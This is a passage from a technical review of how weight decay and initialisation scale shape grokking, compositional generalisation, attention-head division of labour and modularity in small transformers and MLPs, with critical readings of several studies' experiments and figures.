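How much decay is too much also depends on the network. At λ = 1, the network with 820,000 weights generalised reliably, while one with 85 million weights had collapsed to identical patterns by epoch 3,000. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) summarises a study of modular addition by Manir and Rupa, in which networks with too little decay only memorised, while those with too much never formed the representation that the rule needs.

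Verma explains the three outcomes as a trade-off between training loss and the size of the weights. Suppose memorising gives a loss of 0 and a weight penalty of 10λ, while the rule gives a loss of 0.01 and a penalty of 5λ. A collapsed network has no penalty but can only guess among 97 answers, which gives a loss of about 4.6. Memorising then has the lowest total for λ below 0.002, the rule for λ between 0.002 and about 0.92, and collapse above that.

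The lower boundary exists only because memorising fits the training data slightly better than the rule in this example. If they fit equally well, as in the efficiency argument, the rule has the lower total loss at any positive λ up to the point of collapse. The upper boundary always exists, since a large enough penalty outweighs any gain from learning the task. The calculation explains why there can be three outcomes under AdamW, but it can't predict the values of λ at which they change because it assumes an L2 penalty.

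Some networks lost accuracy long after they had generalised. Verma trained 20 networks for 20,000 epochs, five at each of four weight decay strengths. All five networks kept their accuracy at λ = 0.1, as did four at λ = 0.5, three at λ = 1 and four at λ = 2. In one run at λ = 1 that Verma followed in detail, accuracy on held-out pairs ended at 46%.

The losses occurred only at the three higher strengths, but there were only four losses. If they were unrelated to λ, there would still be a 28% chance that none would occur in the five runs at λ = 0.1. The result is better evidence that a network can lose the rule if training continues than that stronger decay makes this more likely. Training for longer is therefore not always safer for someone who wants to analyse the finished network.

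### Similar heads and different heads

Verma measured how similar the attention patterns of different heads are, on a scale where 1 means identical. In a typical run at λ = 1, the average similarity rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time the network generalised. The heads then diverged, and similarity fell to about 0.88 while accuracy stayed high.

Verma intervened in the middle of training to test whether this later change depends on the heads or on the overall size of the weights. Some networks had two of their eight heads reset to random weights, some had their weight norm reduced, and a control group continued unchanged. Verma ran ten seeds of each treatment at λ = 0.015 and ten at λ = 0.05.

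The outcome was the peak variation in how evenly the heads spread their attention. Resetting heads lowered this peak by an average of 0.038 compared with the control group, a clear effect. Reducing the norm lowered it by 0.017, but the interval just included zero. Verma concludes that the arrangement of the heads matters and the norm doesn't.

The evidence for this contrast is mixed. The two treatments differed clearly at λ = 0.05, but when Verma pooled both strengths, the interval for the difference included zero. Resetting a head also changes its attention pattern directly, so an effect on a measure of attention patterns is not surprising. Neither treatment stopped the networks from generalising, except in one network, which Verma excluded because its training broke down after the norm reduction.

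These measurements are more relevant to interpretability than a count of epochs, since there is less to explain in a network with eight nearly identical patterns than in one with eight different ones. But two heads with the same pattern can still copy different information. Verma did not identify what each head computes, and writes that the measures show only when heads diverge and by how much.

### Directions along the training path

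Xu asked how many directions of change are enough to rebuild the finished network. The weights can be treated as a point in a space with about 300,000 dimensions, which moves as the network trains. Xu recorded up to 100 of the point's positions during training, measured each from the starting point, and found the directions that account for most of the movement. Xu then rebuilt the finished network from its starting weights and the leading directions, adding one at a time until accuracy exceeded 90% on every operation.

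| λ | Directions, two operations | Directions, three operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.3 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| 0.2 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 6.0 |

With three operations, the average number of directions is 4.3 at λ of 0.5 or more and 6.3 at λ = 0.3. Xu infers that weight decay compresses the solution. But the number doesn't fall steadily as λ rises. It is lower below λ = 0.3 than at 0.3, and with two operations it is lowest at λ = 0.5. Each average comes from three seeds, which can differ by three or four directions at the same λ.

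Xu describes a sudden jump from chance to high accuracy once there are enough directions. The detailed results, for one seed and three operations, show a more gradual rise. At λ = 1, a single direction gave 20% to 48% accuracy, depending on the operation, compared with about 1% by chance. Three directions gave 74% to 95%.

A network can have many parts even if its training path takes few directions to describe. Each direction is a list of 300,000 changes and can alter every weight in the network. A single direction, the straight line from the starting weights to the finished ones, is always enough to rebuild any network exactly. Xu's method needs more because it chooses directions that describe the whole path. The number of directions therefore describes the training path, and a network with many frequencies could have a simpler path than one with few.

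Xu also tracked the singular values of the query and key matrices. In the runs that generalised, the gap between the largest and second-largest singular values widened, usually shortly before or during the change in accuracy. In runs without weight decay, the two values stayed close together. In the finished attention layer, a matrix with one dominant direction may be easier to study. But Xu compared networks with and without decay, so the result doesn't show a gradual effect of λ. It also doesn't show what the dominant direction represents.

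Xu also measures the commutator, which compares applying the query matrix and then the key matrix with applying them in reverse order. It is about three times as large in the memorising runs. However, larger weights alone would increase the commutator, and rotating a head's channels can change it without affecting the attention scores. It is therefore hard to interpret as a property of the algorithm.

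Xu takes the near-zero cosine similarity between the output matrices as evidence that the operations occupy separate parts of the network. With three operations, the similarity lies between −0.01 and 0.008. Each matrix has about 12,400 entries, and two random matrices of that size typically have a similarity of about 0.009 in magnitude. The values are no lower than unrelated matrices would give, and they were near zero from the start of training, so they do not show that training, or weight decay, made the network modular.

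### Can one compress the finished weights?

The small number of directions seems to conflict with another of Xu's results. Xu took the change in each matrix between the starting and finished weights and kept only its largest singular values. Accuracy was at chance with 64 of the 128 singular values and above 99% with all of them. Accuracy also fell to chance when Xu kept only the larger half of the changes to individual weights, or multiplied every change by 0.95 or 1.05. Xu concludes that the solution uses the full rank of every matrix and can't be compressed.

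By contrast, Yunis (2026) finds in the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that pruned models match the full model better when training uses more weight decay. Yunis also finds that stronger decay lowers the effective rank of weight matrices in networks for image, speech and language tasks.

The difference between the tasks could be part of the explanation, since a language model can lose a few small singular values and still predict most words about as well as before, while in modular addition only the exact answer is correct. It can't be the whole explanation, because Yunis also found low-rank matrices in transformers trained on modular addition. The matrices became low-rank at about the time the transformers generalised, and neither change occurred without enough weight decay.

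The more likely explanation is the quantity that Xu compressed. Xu's tests act on the change in the weights since the start of training, and weight decay erases the starting weights. At η = 0.001 and λ = 1, only about two millionths of a starting weight remains after 13,000 steps. The change in a matrix is then roughly

finished weights − random starting weights.

A random matrix has full rank, so this difference will normally have full rank even if the finished matrix doesn't. If decay has reduced a matrix all the way to zero, the difference is the starting matrix with its signs reversed, so Xu's test would measure full rank even though the finished matrix has rank zero.

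The same problem affects pruning. Suppose a weight starts at 0.03 and ends at 0.001. Ordinary pruning would set it to zero, which makes almost no difference. If Xu's test drops the change instead, the weight returns to 0.03. The test therefore restores random starting values that training had removed, so the loss of accuracy is unsurprising.

Rescaling also brings back part of the starting point. Multiplying the change by 0.95 gives

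0.95 × finished weights + 0.05 × starting weights.

If the starting weights are much larger than the finished ones, a disturbance equal to 5% of the starting weights can be considerable. In Verma's main run at λ = 1, for example, the total weight norm was 55 after 100 epochs and later settled near 28. Xu's network may still be fragile, since a disturbance of this kind destroyed its accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show that multiplying the finished weights by 0.95 would do the same.

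The choice between pruning small weights and pruning small singular values probably matters less. Yunis found that pruning a network's smallest weights preserves its top singular vectors and has much the same effect as lowering its rank. Both methods failed when Xu applied them to the change in the weights since the start of training.

Xu's tests are therefore compatible with final matrices that have low rank and tolerate pruning. Pruning the final matrices at each λ on the same modular task would give a direct comparison. The result would matter for interpretability because a matrix with fewer important directions leaves less to examine, although those directions could still mix several features.

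### A threshold for Fourier structure

In the preprint *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) connect the strength of decay to the waves. They studied modular addition in an MLP with one hidden layer, trained on 80% of all pairs. They replaced 10% of the training answers with random ones to see what the network would store.

Without weight decay, the network learned all the training answers, including the random ones, and got none of the held-out pairs right. At λ = 0.0001, it answered almost all held-out pairs correctly but still reproduced the random answers, so it must have stored them as exceptions to the rule. At λ = 0.0005, it still followed the rule but no longer reproduced the random answers. At λ = 0.001, a ten-thousandth of the coefficient at which Verma's transformer collapsed, training failed to converge.

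The difference between the two middle settings matters for interpretability. Both networks generalise, but only the first has exceptions to the rule that an explanation must also cover. The efficiency argument doesn't rule out this difference, because it compares circuits that fit the same examples, and the rule can't produce the random answers. Storing a random answer lowers the loss in a way the rule can't, so the network keeps it only if that gain is larger than the weight penalty for storing it.

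Wang and colleagues also derived how waves grow inside a single neuron at the beginning of training. For a given frequency, let u and v be the strengths of the wave in the neuron's weights from the two inputs, and w its strength in the weights to the output. While all weights are small, and ignoring the phases of the waves,

rate of change of u = Cvw − λu,

where C is a positive constant. The strengths v and w follow the same pattern. If all three have the same value x, this becomes

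rate of change of x = x(Cx − λ).

The wave grows if x starts above λ/C and fades if it starts below. With C = 1 and λ = 0.1, a wave that starts at 0.12 grows, and one that starts at 0.08 disappears. Growth speeds up as x increases, so the frequency that starts with the largest x soon becomes much larger than the others in the same neuron. Each surviving neuron therefore has one dominant frequency, and fewer neurons survive when λ is larger.

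The experiments fit this description. The weights of most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few neurons that grew were strongly concentrated on one frequency. Their growth came mainly from the correct training examples and hardly at all from the random ones.

The derivation explains why each neuron has a threshold, but not why the whole network would use only a few frequencies. Nothing in it makes two neurons settle on the same frequency, so a wide network with many surviving neurons could still use every frequency, as in Morwani and colleagues' theorem. The derivation predicts that stronger decay would reduce the number of frequencies only when too few neurons survived to cover them all. It therefore can't explain why Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which had hundreds of active neurons, used just five frequencies.

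## Composing two operations: a rule for each step or a stored answer for each pair

A network that learns modular addition either finds the rule or stores its training answers. When a task combines several operations, the network can also learn what each combination does without learning the separate operations. It then handles new inputs for the combinations it was trained on, but fails on any combination missing from its training data.

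The anchor-function task separates these possibilities. Zhang, Lin and colleagues used it in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (2024) and extended the work in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025). Each input has nine tokens. Two neighbouring tokens, the anchors, each stand for an operation (+5, +1, −2 or −8), and the other seven are numbers from 20 to 100. The network must apply both operations to the number just before the anchors and ignore the other numbers.

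Four operations make 16 ordered pairs, and the training data in the 2025 version contain 14 of them. The pairs (−2, −8) and (−8, −2) are missing, although both operations occur in other pairs. To test the 14 familiar pairs, Zhang and colleagues put numbers in positions where those numbers never occur in training.

Suppose the number is 50 and the pair is (+5, −2), which occurs in training. A network with a rule for each operation goes from 50 to 55 to 53. A network that stores an answer for each pair looks up "+3" and also gets 53. If the pair is instead (−2, −8), which does not occur in training, the rules give 48 and then 40. The second network has no stored answer for this pair, so the training data doesn't determine its output. The table below counts what an idealised network would have to store.

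| What the network stores | Entries | Familiar pair, number in a new position | Missing pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer for each number, position and pair | 6,804 | wrong | wrong |
| An answer for each number and pair | 1,134 | right | wrong |
| A shift for each pair | 14 | right | wrong |
| A shift for each operation | 4 | right | right |

In the 2024 version, a wrong answer is more informative because it can show that the network has stored answers for pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained the network to subtract 6 for the pair (−2, −8), although applying both operations would subtract 10. They left only the reversed pair, (−8, −2), out of training. Given 50 and the reversed pair, a network that applies each operation answers 40, while one that stores pairs and ignores their order answers 44.

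### Three outcomes

Zhang and colleagues first varied the size of the starting weights. They drew the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/d^γ, where d is the number of inputs to a layer, so a larger γ means smaller starting weights. With 400 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.05 for γ = 0.5, a common default, and about 0.008 for γ = 0.8.

The main network in the 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues uses the GPT-2 design, with ten layers and ten attention heads. They kept λ at 0.01 and found three phases as γ rose and the starting weights shrank. With the largest starting weights, the network did poorly even on familiar pairs. With smaller weights, it handled familiar pairs but failed on the missing ones. With the smallest, it got both right.

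The middle phase has two variants. Towards its upper end, the network usually gave the same wrong answer for (−2, −8) and (−8, −2). It had learned that order doesn't matter without learning what each operation does. With larger starting weights, it treated the two orders as unrelated.

### Which solution does a network use?

Accuracy alone can't show how a network reaches its answers, so Zhang and colleagues took a smaller network, with two layers and one head, and blocked the attention connections that carry one token's information. They again varied only the starting weights.

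They first hid the number so that the anchors determined most of the output. The outputs for different pairs overlapped in the first phase and formed separate clusters in the second, with one cluster either for each ordered pair or for both orders together. A network that has learned the separate operations also treats the two orders alike, so this test can't identify it.

Hiding the second anchor can test whether a network represents the intermediate result. The inputs 50 with +5 and 57 with −2 both give 55 after one operation, so a network that represents this result should produce similar outputs for them when the second anchor is hidden. The outputs were mostly dissimilar in the second phase and similar in the third.

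A network that has learned the rule can handle both operations in parallel rather than one after the other, because additions can be combined in any order. In the 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues traced the strongest attention connections in a two-layer network of this kind. Its first layer copied the number to each of the two anchors separately, and its second layer combined the results. In the network that stored pairs, the first layer merged the two anchors and the second brought in the number.

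Training speed gives further evidence. In the 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues changed the answers for some pairs so that they no longer followed the operations. Networks with small starting weights needed more epochs as the number of exceptions rose. Networks with larger starting weights needed about the same number of epochs throughout, as one would expect if they were storing an answer for each pair anyway.

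### Aligned neurons, ordered embeddings and lower rank

The three phases also differ in their weights. Zhang and colleagues compared the input weights of the units in the first layer's query matrix. At γ = 0.2 the weights pointed in unrelated directions, at γ = 0.5 some began to align, and at γ = 0.8 they fell into a few groups with nearly the same direction. Researchers call this alignment "condensation". Many units in a condensed layer respond to the same thing, so the layer behaves like a smaller one.

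The embeddings of the numbers can't all align, because the network has to tell the numbers apart. In the third phase, they formed an ordered pattern, with steps of 3 along one direction and steps of 4 along another. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this pattern comes from the operations, since any two of them differ by a sum of 3s and 4s. For example, +5 and −8 differ by 13, or 3 + 3 + 3 + 4. The embeddings showed no clear order in the other two phases.

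To compare many networks, they used the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. Three equal singular values give a stable rank of 3, while singular values of 3, 1 and 0.2 give 1.12. The stable rank of the query matrix fell from the first phase to the third. Within a phase, it stayed fairly constant across combinations of λ and γ, so it seems to depend more on which solution the network found than on λ.

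### Separating decay from small starting weights

The first sweep provides little evidence about the effect of weight decay, because at λ = 0.01 and a peak learning rate of 0.00015, decay removes at most about 13% of a weight that the gradient does not maintain over the run's roughly 92,000 steps. The three phases in that sweep must therefore come almost entirely from the starting weights.

Zhang and colleagues then varied λ and γ together, with three runs per combination. As both rose, the networks shifted from memorising towards learning the separate operations, and their query matrices condensed more. Because decay and starting weights had similar effects, the 2025 study treats them as two forms of "complexity control".

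The clearest test of λ is in an appendix to the 2024 paper. Zhang and colleagues fixed γ at 0.5 in a three-layer network and left both orders of the pair out of training. They varied λ from 0.003 to 0.3 and the peak learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.0006. Accuracy on the missing pair, averaged over nine runs, rose as either setting increased. The query matrix also condensed more, and the embeddings became more ordered. Stronger decay can thus lead the network to learn the rule without smaller starting weights.

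If these runs were as long as the others, the strongest setting had a time constant of about 5,600 steps, short enough to erase unsupported starting weights. At the weakest setting, it was almost 7 million steps, so nearly all of those weights remained. Decay may therefore do gradually what small starting weights do from the beginning. But this network has layer normalisation, so a larger λ may act like a larger learning rate. Since a larger learning rate also helped, the experiment can't show which effect of λ was responsible.

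Most of the tests on other data don't separate the two causes either. Zhang and colleagues compared networks that had small starting weights and strong decay with networks that had large starting weights and weak decay. The first group did better on SCAN, where a network translates commands into actions, and on COGS, which tests new sentence structures. With 20,000 training examples, both groups scored above 99% on familiar COGS structures but still differed clearly on new ones. The first group also learned faster and generalised better on PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems. GPT-2 Medium networks trained on 40 billion tokens of code and encyclopedia text predicted text better when they had smaller starting weights, but that comparison did not vary λ.

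### When the decay acts

Zhang and colleagues kept λ constant within each run. The preprint *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) instead applies decay for only part of training. Ali replaced the four additions with eight random permutations of 16 symbols. The order of two permutations usually matters, so a network can't solve the task by adding shifts. The training data contain 45 of the 64 ordered pairs, and the other 19 test whether the network can combine the operations.

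Ali trained two-layer transformers for 20,000 steps with AdamW, using three random seeds per schedule. In every schedule with decay, λ times the number of steps with decay was 20, so the total decay was the same. Accuracy on the missing pairs was 15% without decay and 91% with a constant λ of 0.001.

| When decay was on | 5,000 steps at λ = 0.004 | 2,000 steps at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 15% | 10% |
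| Middle | 91% | 85% |
| Late | 74% | 50% |

Weight decay applied for a quarter of the run worked as well as constant decay if it came in the middle, but no better than none if it came at the start. Ali describes a critical window outside which decay has essentially no effect, but the results for late decay don't fit this description. Ali's introduction gives chance-level accuracy for decay in the last 5,000 steps, while the detailed results give 74%.

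The start of the window is much sharper. When Ali shifted the 5,000 steps of decay by small amounts, accuracy rose from 15% to 61% with decay beginning at step 100, and to 93% with decay beginning at step 400. Ali argues that early decay does nothing because neither the memorising circuit nor the rule has formed, so it shrinks both equally.

However, the schedules that begin at steps 0 and 400 share 92% of their decay steps and differ only in the first 400 steps and in steps 5,000 to 5,400. Their results more likely differ because decay in the first 400 steps does harm. Decay from the very start may keep the network from learning anything until the decay ends, after which the network memorises. After 400 steps without decay, the network may have learned enough to withstand it. Constant decay of 0.003 or more also failed at this starting scale, which supports this explanation. Training accuracy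 during the first 5,000 steps would show whether it is right.

Ali also gives a mathematical argument based on a simplified model, which has a stored matrix for each pair and a shared part that represents the rule. The shared part transforms the symbol with one fixed matrix, and the pair determines only a number that multiplies the result. For a given symbol, the shared part can produce only multiples of one output. This means it can't represent different permutations for different pairs, so the argument's proofs don't apply to a network that composes the operations.

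Decay in the middle of training also did better than constant decay in two variations. In four-layer networks, it averaged about 50%, compared with 15% for constant decay. With gradient descent and momentum instead of AdamW, it gave 99%, compared with 52%. Constant decay can therefore be a poor choice even when the total amount of decay is the same.

Ali found that smaller starting weights made success less reliable, contrary to Zhang and colleagues' trend. With starting weights at half the common default size, 8 of 12 networks got more than half of the missing pairs right, compared with all 12 at 1.1 times the default. But this range covers only about γ = 0.48 to 0.67 in Zhang and colleagues' notation, so it excludes the much smaller weights at γ = 0.8.

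Stronger decay did not always help either, even though it kept lowering the effective rank. Ali measured the effective rank of the value matrices a fifth of the way through training. It ranges from 1, when a single direction dominates, to 64, when all directions are equally strong. The table gives averages over eight runs for each constant λ.

| λ | Effective rank early in training | Final accuracy on missing pairs |
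|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 14% |
| 0.0003 | 38.2 | 68% |
| 0.001 | 32.5 | 93% |
| 0.003 | 25.6 | 28% |
| 0.01 | 21.6 | 11% |

The networks that learned to combine operations had intermediate ranks. When the rank fell further, the network lost the rule. A network's low rank can thus mean either that it has found a compact solution or that weight decay has removed directions the network needed.

### Why modular addition showed no window

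Ali also trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 67. It reached 95% accuracy on held-out pairs after about 700 steps with constant decay, compared with about 3,500 when decay was applied only between 10% and 60% of the run. Both schedules ended near 100%. Ali concludes that grokking needs continuous weight decay, whereas the permutation task needs it only while the network is settling on a solution.

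The comparison is too narrow to establish this difference because it covers a single window, with no early or late ones. If the runs lasted at least 15,000 steps, like the others in the preprint, decay in that window began at step 1,500 or later, when the network with constant decay had already generalised. Much of the delay could be the wait for decay to begin.

It is also unclear how strong the decay was in these runs. Ali's printed update rule multiplies λ by the learning rate, which is 0.003 in the permutation task. An unsupported weight would then lose only 6% during a 5,000-step window, which is surprisingly little for such a large effect. If the code leaves out the learning rate, as Loshchilov and Hutter's notation does, the same window lasts 20 time constants. The 700 steps of modular addition, at λ = 0.01, would then last 7 time constants, close to the 8 to 10 in most of Xu's runs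 with two operations. This makes it more plausible that the code leaves out the learning rate, but it also makes Ali's λ values hard to compare with those in other papers.

### Chaining stored facts

In the tasks above, a network needs only a few operations. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied tasks that also require it to store many facts. In their two-hop task, the network has to chain two facts. For example, if Ann's teacher is Ben and Ben was born in Rome, then Ann's teacher was born in Rome.

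They generated 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each and trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts and some of the two-hop combinations. They used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0001 and λ = 0.1. The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it could answer fewer than 10% of new combinations. It approached perfect accuracy on these only after about 50 times as many steps. If the learning rate stayed constant, that is about 7 time constants of weight decay, again close to the figures for modular addition.

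To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced single activations with those from a different input and checked whether the answer changed. They also translated activations into the words they most strongly predicted. In the finished network, the lower layers look up the first fact and find Ben, and the upper layers then look up Ben's birthplace. The connection from the intermediate result to the answer was very weak when the network had only memorised, and it grew during the long period before the network generalised.

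Wang and colleagues explain the change by circuit efficiency, using the number of stored facts as a rough measure of how efficient each circuit is. They set aside 5% of the single facts, leaving 38,000 to combine. With 7.2 training combinations for each of these facts, a memorising network stores about 312,000 items. The two-step circuit needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 76,000 items. Stronger weight decay made the network generalise sooner, as expected from this explanation, and so did more combinations per fact. With 18 per fact, accuracy on new combinations reached 96.7% before the network had fully fitted its training data.

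A larger dataset with the same number of combinations per fact did not change this pattern. This is compatible with Varma and colleagues' critical dataset size because here, unlike in modular addition, the weight norm that both circuits need grows with the dataset.

The two-step circuit also has a limit that weight decay doesn't remove. Wang and colleagues set aside some facts that appeared in training only on their own, and the network never learned to combine them, even after 2 million steps. Its lower layers could look up such a fact, but its upper layers had no copy to use in the second step. Storing an extra copy would require larger weights without lowering the training loss, so training with weight decay doesn't favor it. A variant that shared weights between layers did better on these facts.

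In a second task, the network had to compare two entities, for example by age. It again generalised long after fitting the training data, but this time it also succeeded with facts that had never appeared in a training comparison. Its lower layers looked up both values in parallel and its upper layers compared them, so one copy of each fact was enough. Both tasks used the standard λ of 0.1, so the difference in how far the networks generalised came from where their circuits stored the facts, not from the strength of decay.

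## Sorting lists: attention heads that divide the work with or without weight decay

In modular addition and the composition tasks, weight decay affected whether a network learned a rule. It could also affect how a network divides the work among its parts. Theory gives no reason to expect weight decay to make networks more modular, since Shenouda and colleagues proved that an L2 penalty favours shared neurons when two outputs can use similar features. Attention heads are convenient for studying this division of work because one can see what each head copies.

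In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer transformer without an MLP to sort ten different numbers between 0 and 50. Callum McDougall had posed the task as a public challenge in 2023. The input is the unsorted list, a separator and the sorted list, so a list of three numbers would be 8, 3, 5, separator, 3, 5, 8. The network predicts each number in the sorted list from everything before that number. They trained the main network, which has two heads and layer normalisation, on 150,000 lists with a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.005.

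### How a head sorts

Without an MLP, two tables describe most of what a head does. Each has a row and a column for every token:

query-key table = W_E W_Q W_Kᵀ W_Eᵀ

output-value table = W_E W_V W_O W_U.

W_E is the embedding matrix, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and the other matrices belong to the head. Row 3, column 5 of the query-key table is the attention score that 5 gets when 3 is the current number. In the output-value table, the same entry is the amount that attending to a 3 adds to the logit for 5. The tables leave out token positions and layer normalisation.

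In a trained network, each row of the query-key table has its highest scores just to the right of the diagonal, so the head attends most to numbers slightly larger than the current one. The output-value table has high values on the diagonal, so the head copies whatever it attends to. In the short example, when the current number is 3, the head attends more to 5 than to 8 and copies 5.

Close numbers are harder to separate. Suppose the current number is 10 and the list also contains 12 and 15. If the scores fall by 1 with each column, 12 scores 3 points more than 15 and gets e³ (about 20) times as much attention. If they fall by only 0.1, 12 gets 1.35 times as much, and the network can easily pick the wrong number.

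### From overlapping heads to separate ranges

Urdshals and Urdshals tracked the network's complexity with two measures. One is circuit rank, the sum of the ranks of all the query-key and output-value tables. Each table starts with rank 48, the number of channels in a head, so the total for two heads starts at 192.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings around a minimum whose loss is less than ε above it. For small ε,

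V(ε) ≈ c · ε^LLC · (−ln ε)^(m − 1),

where c is a constant and m is a positive whole number. For two weights x and y and a loss of x² + y², the settings within ε form a disc of area πε, so the coefficient is 1. If the loss is only x², y can take any value in the neighbourhood. The area is then proportional to √ε, and the coefficient is ½. A lower coefficient therefore means that more settings work almost equally well, which Urdshals and Urdshals interpret as a simpler solution.

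They estimated the coefficient by sampling weights near the trained ones and measuring how much the loss rose on average. The coefficient is defined at a minimum of the loss, which a network in training has not reached, so they rely on how it changes during training rather than on its exact value.

The main network went through three stages. It learned to sort within the first few hundred steps, while the learning coefficient rose. It then reached a plateau, during which the two heads copied partly overlapping ranges of numbers. In the last stage, which Urdshals and Urdshals call vocabulary-splitting, the heads divided the range, each copying its own unbroken blocks of numbers. The loss, the circuit rank and the learning coefficient all fell during this stage.

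### The split without weight decay

The heads also split the range when Urdshals and Urdshals removed weight decay. The table compares four versions of the two-head network.

| Network | Circuit rank | Learning coefficient | Division between the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| With decay and layer normalisation | falls as the heads split | falls moderately | clear |
| No decay | does not fall | falls sharply between steps 1,985 and 10,066 | clear only below about 20, with noisier tables |
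| Decay, no layer normalisation | falls sharply between steps 71 and 348 | peaks around steps 18,000 to 27,000, then falls | appears late |
| Neither | avoids the early low-rank phase | peaks around step 391, then falls | partial, below about 20 |

By step 133, the network without decay had learned to sort, and it ended with the lowest loss of all the networks trained. It also did better than the main network on lists whose numbers are closer together than those in its training data.

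Urdshals and Urdshals conclude that networks tend toward simpler solutions even without a regulariser. Their evidence supports this only if "simpler" means having a lower learning coefficient, which fell without weight decay. The circuit rank did not fall, and a person would find the noisier tables harder to interpret. The heads divided the work without weight decay, but weight decay made the division cleaner.

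This comparison is informative only if the decay was strong enough to matter. Urdshals and Urdshals call their optimiser Adam but cite Loshchilov and Hutter, so λ = 0.005 could mean an L2 penalty or decoupled decay. With decoupled decay, a weight that the training loss does not maintain would shrink by less than 0.2% in 348 steps, far too little to explain the sharp early fall in rank. An L2 penalty inside Adam can move such a weight by about 0.001 per step, enough to bring a typical starting weight of about 0.1 to zero in a hundred steps. They probably used an L2 penalty, in which case removing it was a substantial change.

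The networks without layer normalisation show that weight decay can lower the rank while making the task harder to learn. With decay, the rank fell early, while the network was still getting only 20% of its answers right. Its accuracy took tens of thousands of steps to recover and never reached 100%. The network with neither decay nor normalisation had learned to sort by step 391. Urdshals and Urdshals suspect that decay pushed the tables into simple low-rank patterns before the network could learn to sort.

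### Gaps in the data and copy-suppression

The training data had a larger effect on how the heads divided the work. Urdshals and Urdshals varied the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists (2 and 3 in the list 3, 5, 8). Smaller average gaps led to smaller blocks. Separating close numbers requires steep scores, and a head's scores can fall more steeply across a small block without increasing in overall size. The average gap times the steepness (relative to the size of the scores) stayed close to 0.5 across a roughly tenfold range of average gaps. Urdshals and Urdshals did not test this explanation by changing the steepness directly.

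On some datasets, the heads do not split the range. In copy-suppression, one head copies numbers from the whole range, while the other attends to the same numbers but lowers their logits, because the diagonal of its output-value table is negative. In one-head sorting, the values in the weaker head's tables are orders of magnitude smaller than those in the other's. The table gives selected results, all with weight decay.

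| Numbers per list | Average gap | Variance of the gaps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.6 | one-head sorting |
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.7 | copy-suppression |
| 10 | 2.7 | 3.9 | split range |
| 10 | 4.8 | 3.9 | one-head sorting |
| 10 | 5.2 | 8.2 | copy-suppression |
| 10 | 5.2 | 10.8 | split range |
| 22 | 2.3 | 2.6 | split range |

For lists of ten with a similar average gap, the outcome changes from one-head sorting to copy-suppression and then to heads splitting the range as the gaps become more varied. But the average and variance alone don't determine the outcome. The lists of 22 numbers in the last row produced a split, even though their gaps are almost the same as those of the lists of ten in the second row.

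Removing the suppressing head left accuracy unchanged but raised the loss slightly and made the network less confident. In GPT-2, by contrast, McDougall and colleagues found evidence in 2023 that copy-suppression reduces overconfidence. GPT-2's suppressing heads are in later layers than the heads they correct, while the two heads here work in parallel. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that copy-suppression adjusts confidence in whichever direction lowers the loss, and that a network that is always right benefits from being more confident.

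They attribute the weaker head's decline to weight decay. When the gaps vary little, a second head reduces the loss too little to offset the decay, so its weights shrink. A head too small to dominate any block can still make small corrections across the whole range, but on the simplest data it nearly disappears. The weaker head's share of the total weight norm fits this account, since it clearly separates the three outcomes.

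If the account is right, stronger decay should make splits less common, because fewer datasets would support a second head. Decay would then make the network smaller rather than more modular. Urdshals and Urdshals expect the thresholds to depend on λ but did not vary it.

A split could also be temporary. In a four-head network trained with weight decay, three heads first divided the range and the fourth suppressed copying. After about 150,000 steps, one head had expanded to the whole range and did most of the sorting.

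### Heads that specialise one after another

In a different task, heads also specialised without weight decay. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, generated sequences in which each token depends on the twelve before it. These twelve form three groups of four, and nearer groups have more influence. They trained a one-layer transformer with three heads to predict the next token.

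At first, all three heads attended evenly to every position. By step 60, they all attended mainly to the most influential group. One head had moved to the second group by step 300, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group.

Yüksel and colleagues explain this order with a simplified model that has no weight decay. If the heads start out nearly identical, they learn the strongest pattern together, each supplying about a third of it. The remaining error then comes from the other two groups. Small differences between the heads grow until one head moves to the second group and the others adjust to compensate. When the starting attention weights were exactly zero, the heads stayed identical and learned only one pattern. In this model, prediction error and small starting differences are enough to make heads specialise.

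They also trained the transformer without weight decay and saw "almost no difference", though they do not show the results. This is weaker evidence than the sorting experiment. With λ = 0.01, a learning rate of 0.003 and 2,000 steps, AdamW's decay shrinks a weight that receives no gradient by at most about 6%, so turning it off could hardly have changed much. The result doesn't rule out an effect from stronger decay or longer training.

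### Direct measurements of modularity

Unlike attention layers, which are already divided into heads, feedforward networks have no built-in grouping of neurons. Researchers must therefore decide which neurons belong together before they can test whether they form modules. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, grouped neurons by how similar their functions are. They trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with different strengths of an L2 penalty, an L1 penalty and dropout (which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training), and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy.

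For each hidden layer, they looked for the grouping with the highest modularity score:

Q = share of similarity within groups − share expected by chance.

Suppose four neurons form two pairs, with similarity 1 within each pair and 0 between pairs. All the similarity is within pairs, compared with the half expected by chance, so Q is 0.5. If all four neurons are equally similar to one another, no grouping has a Q above 0.

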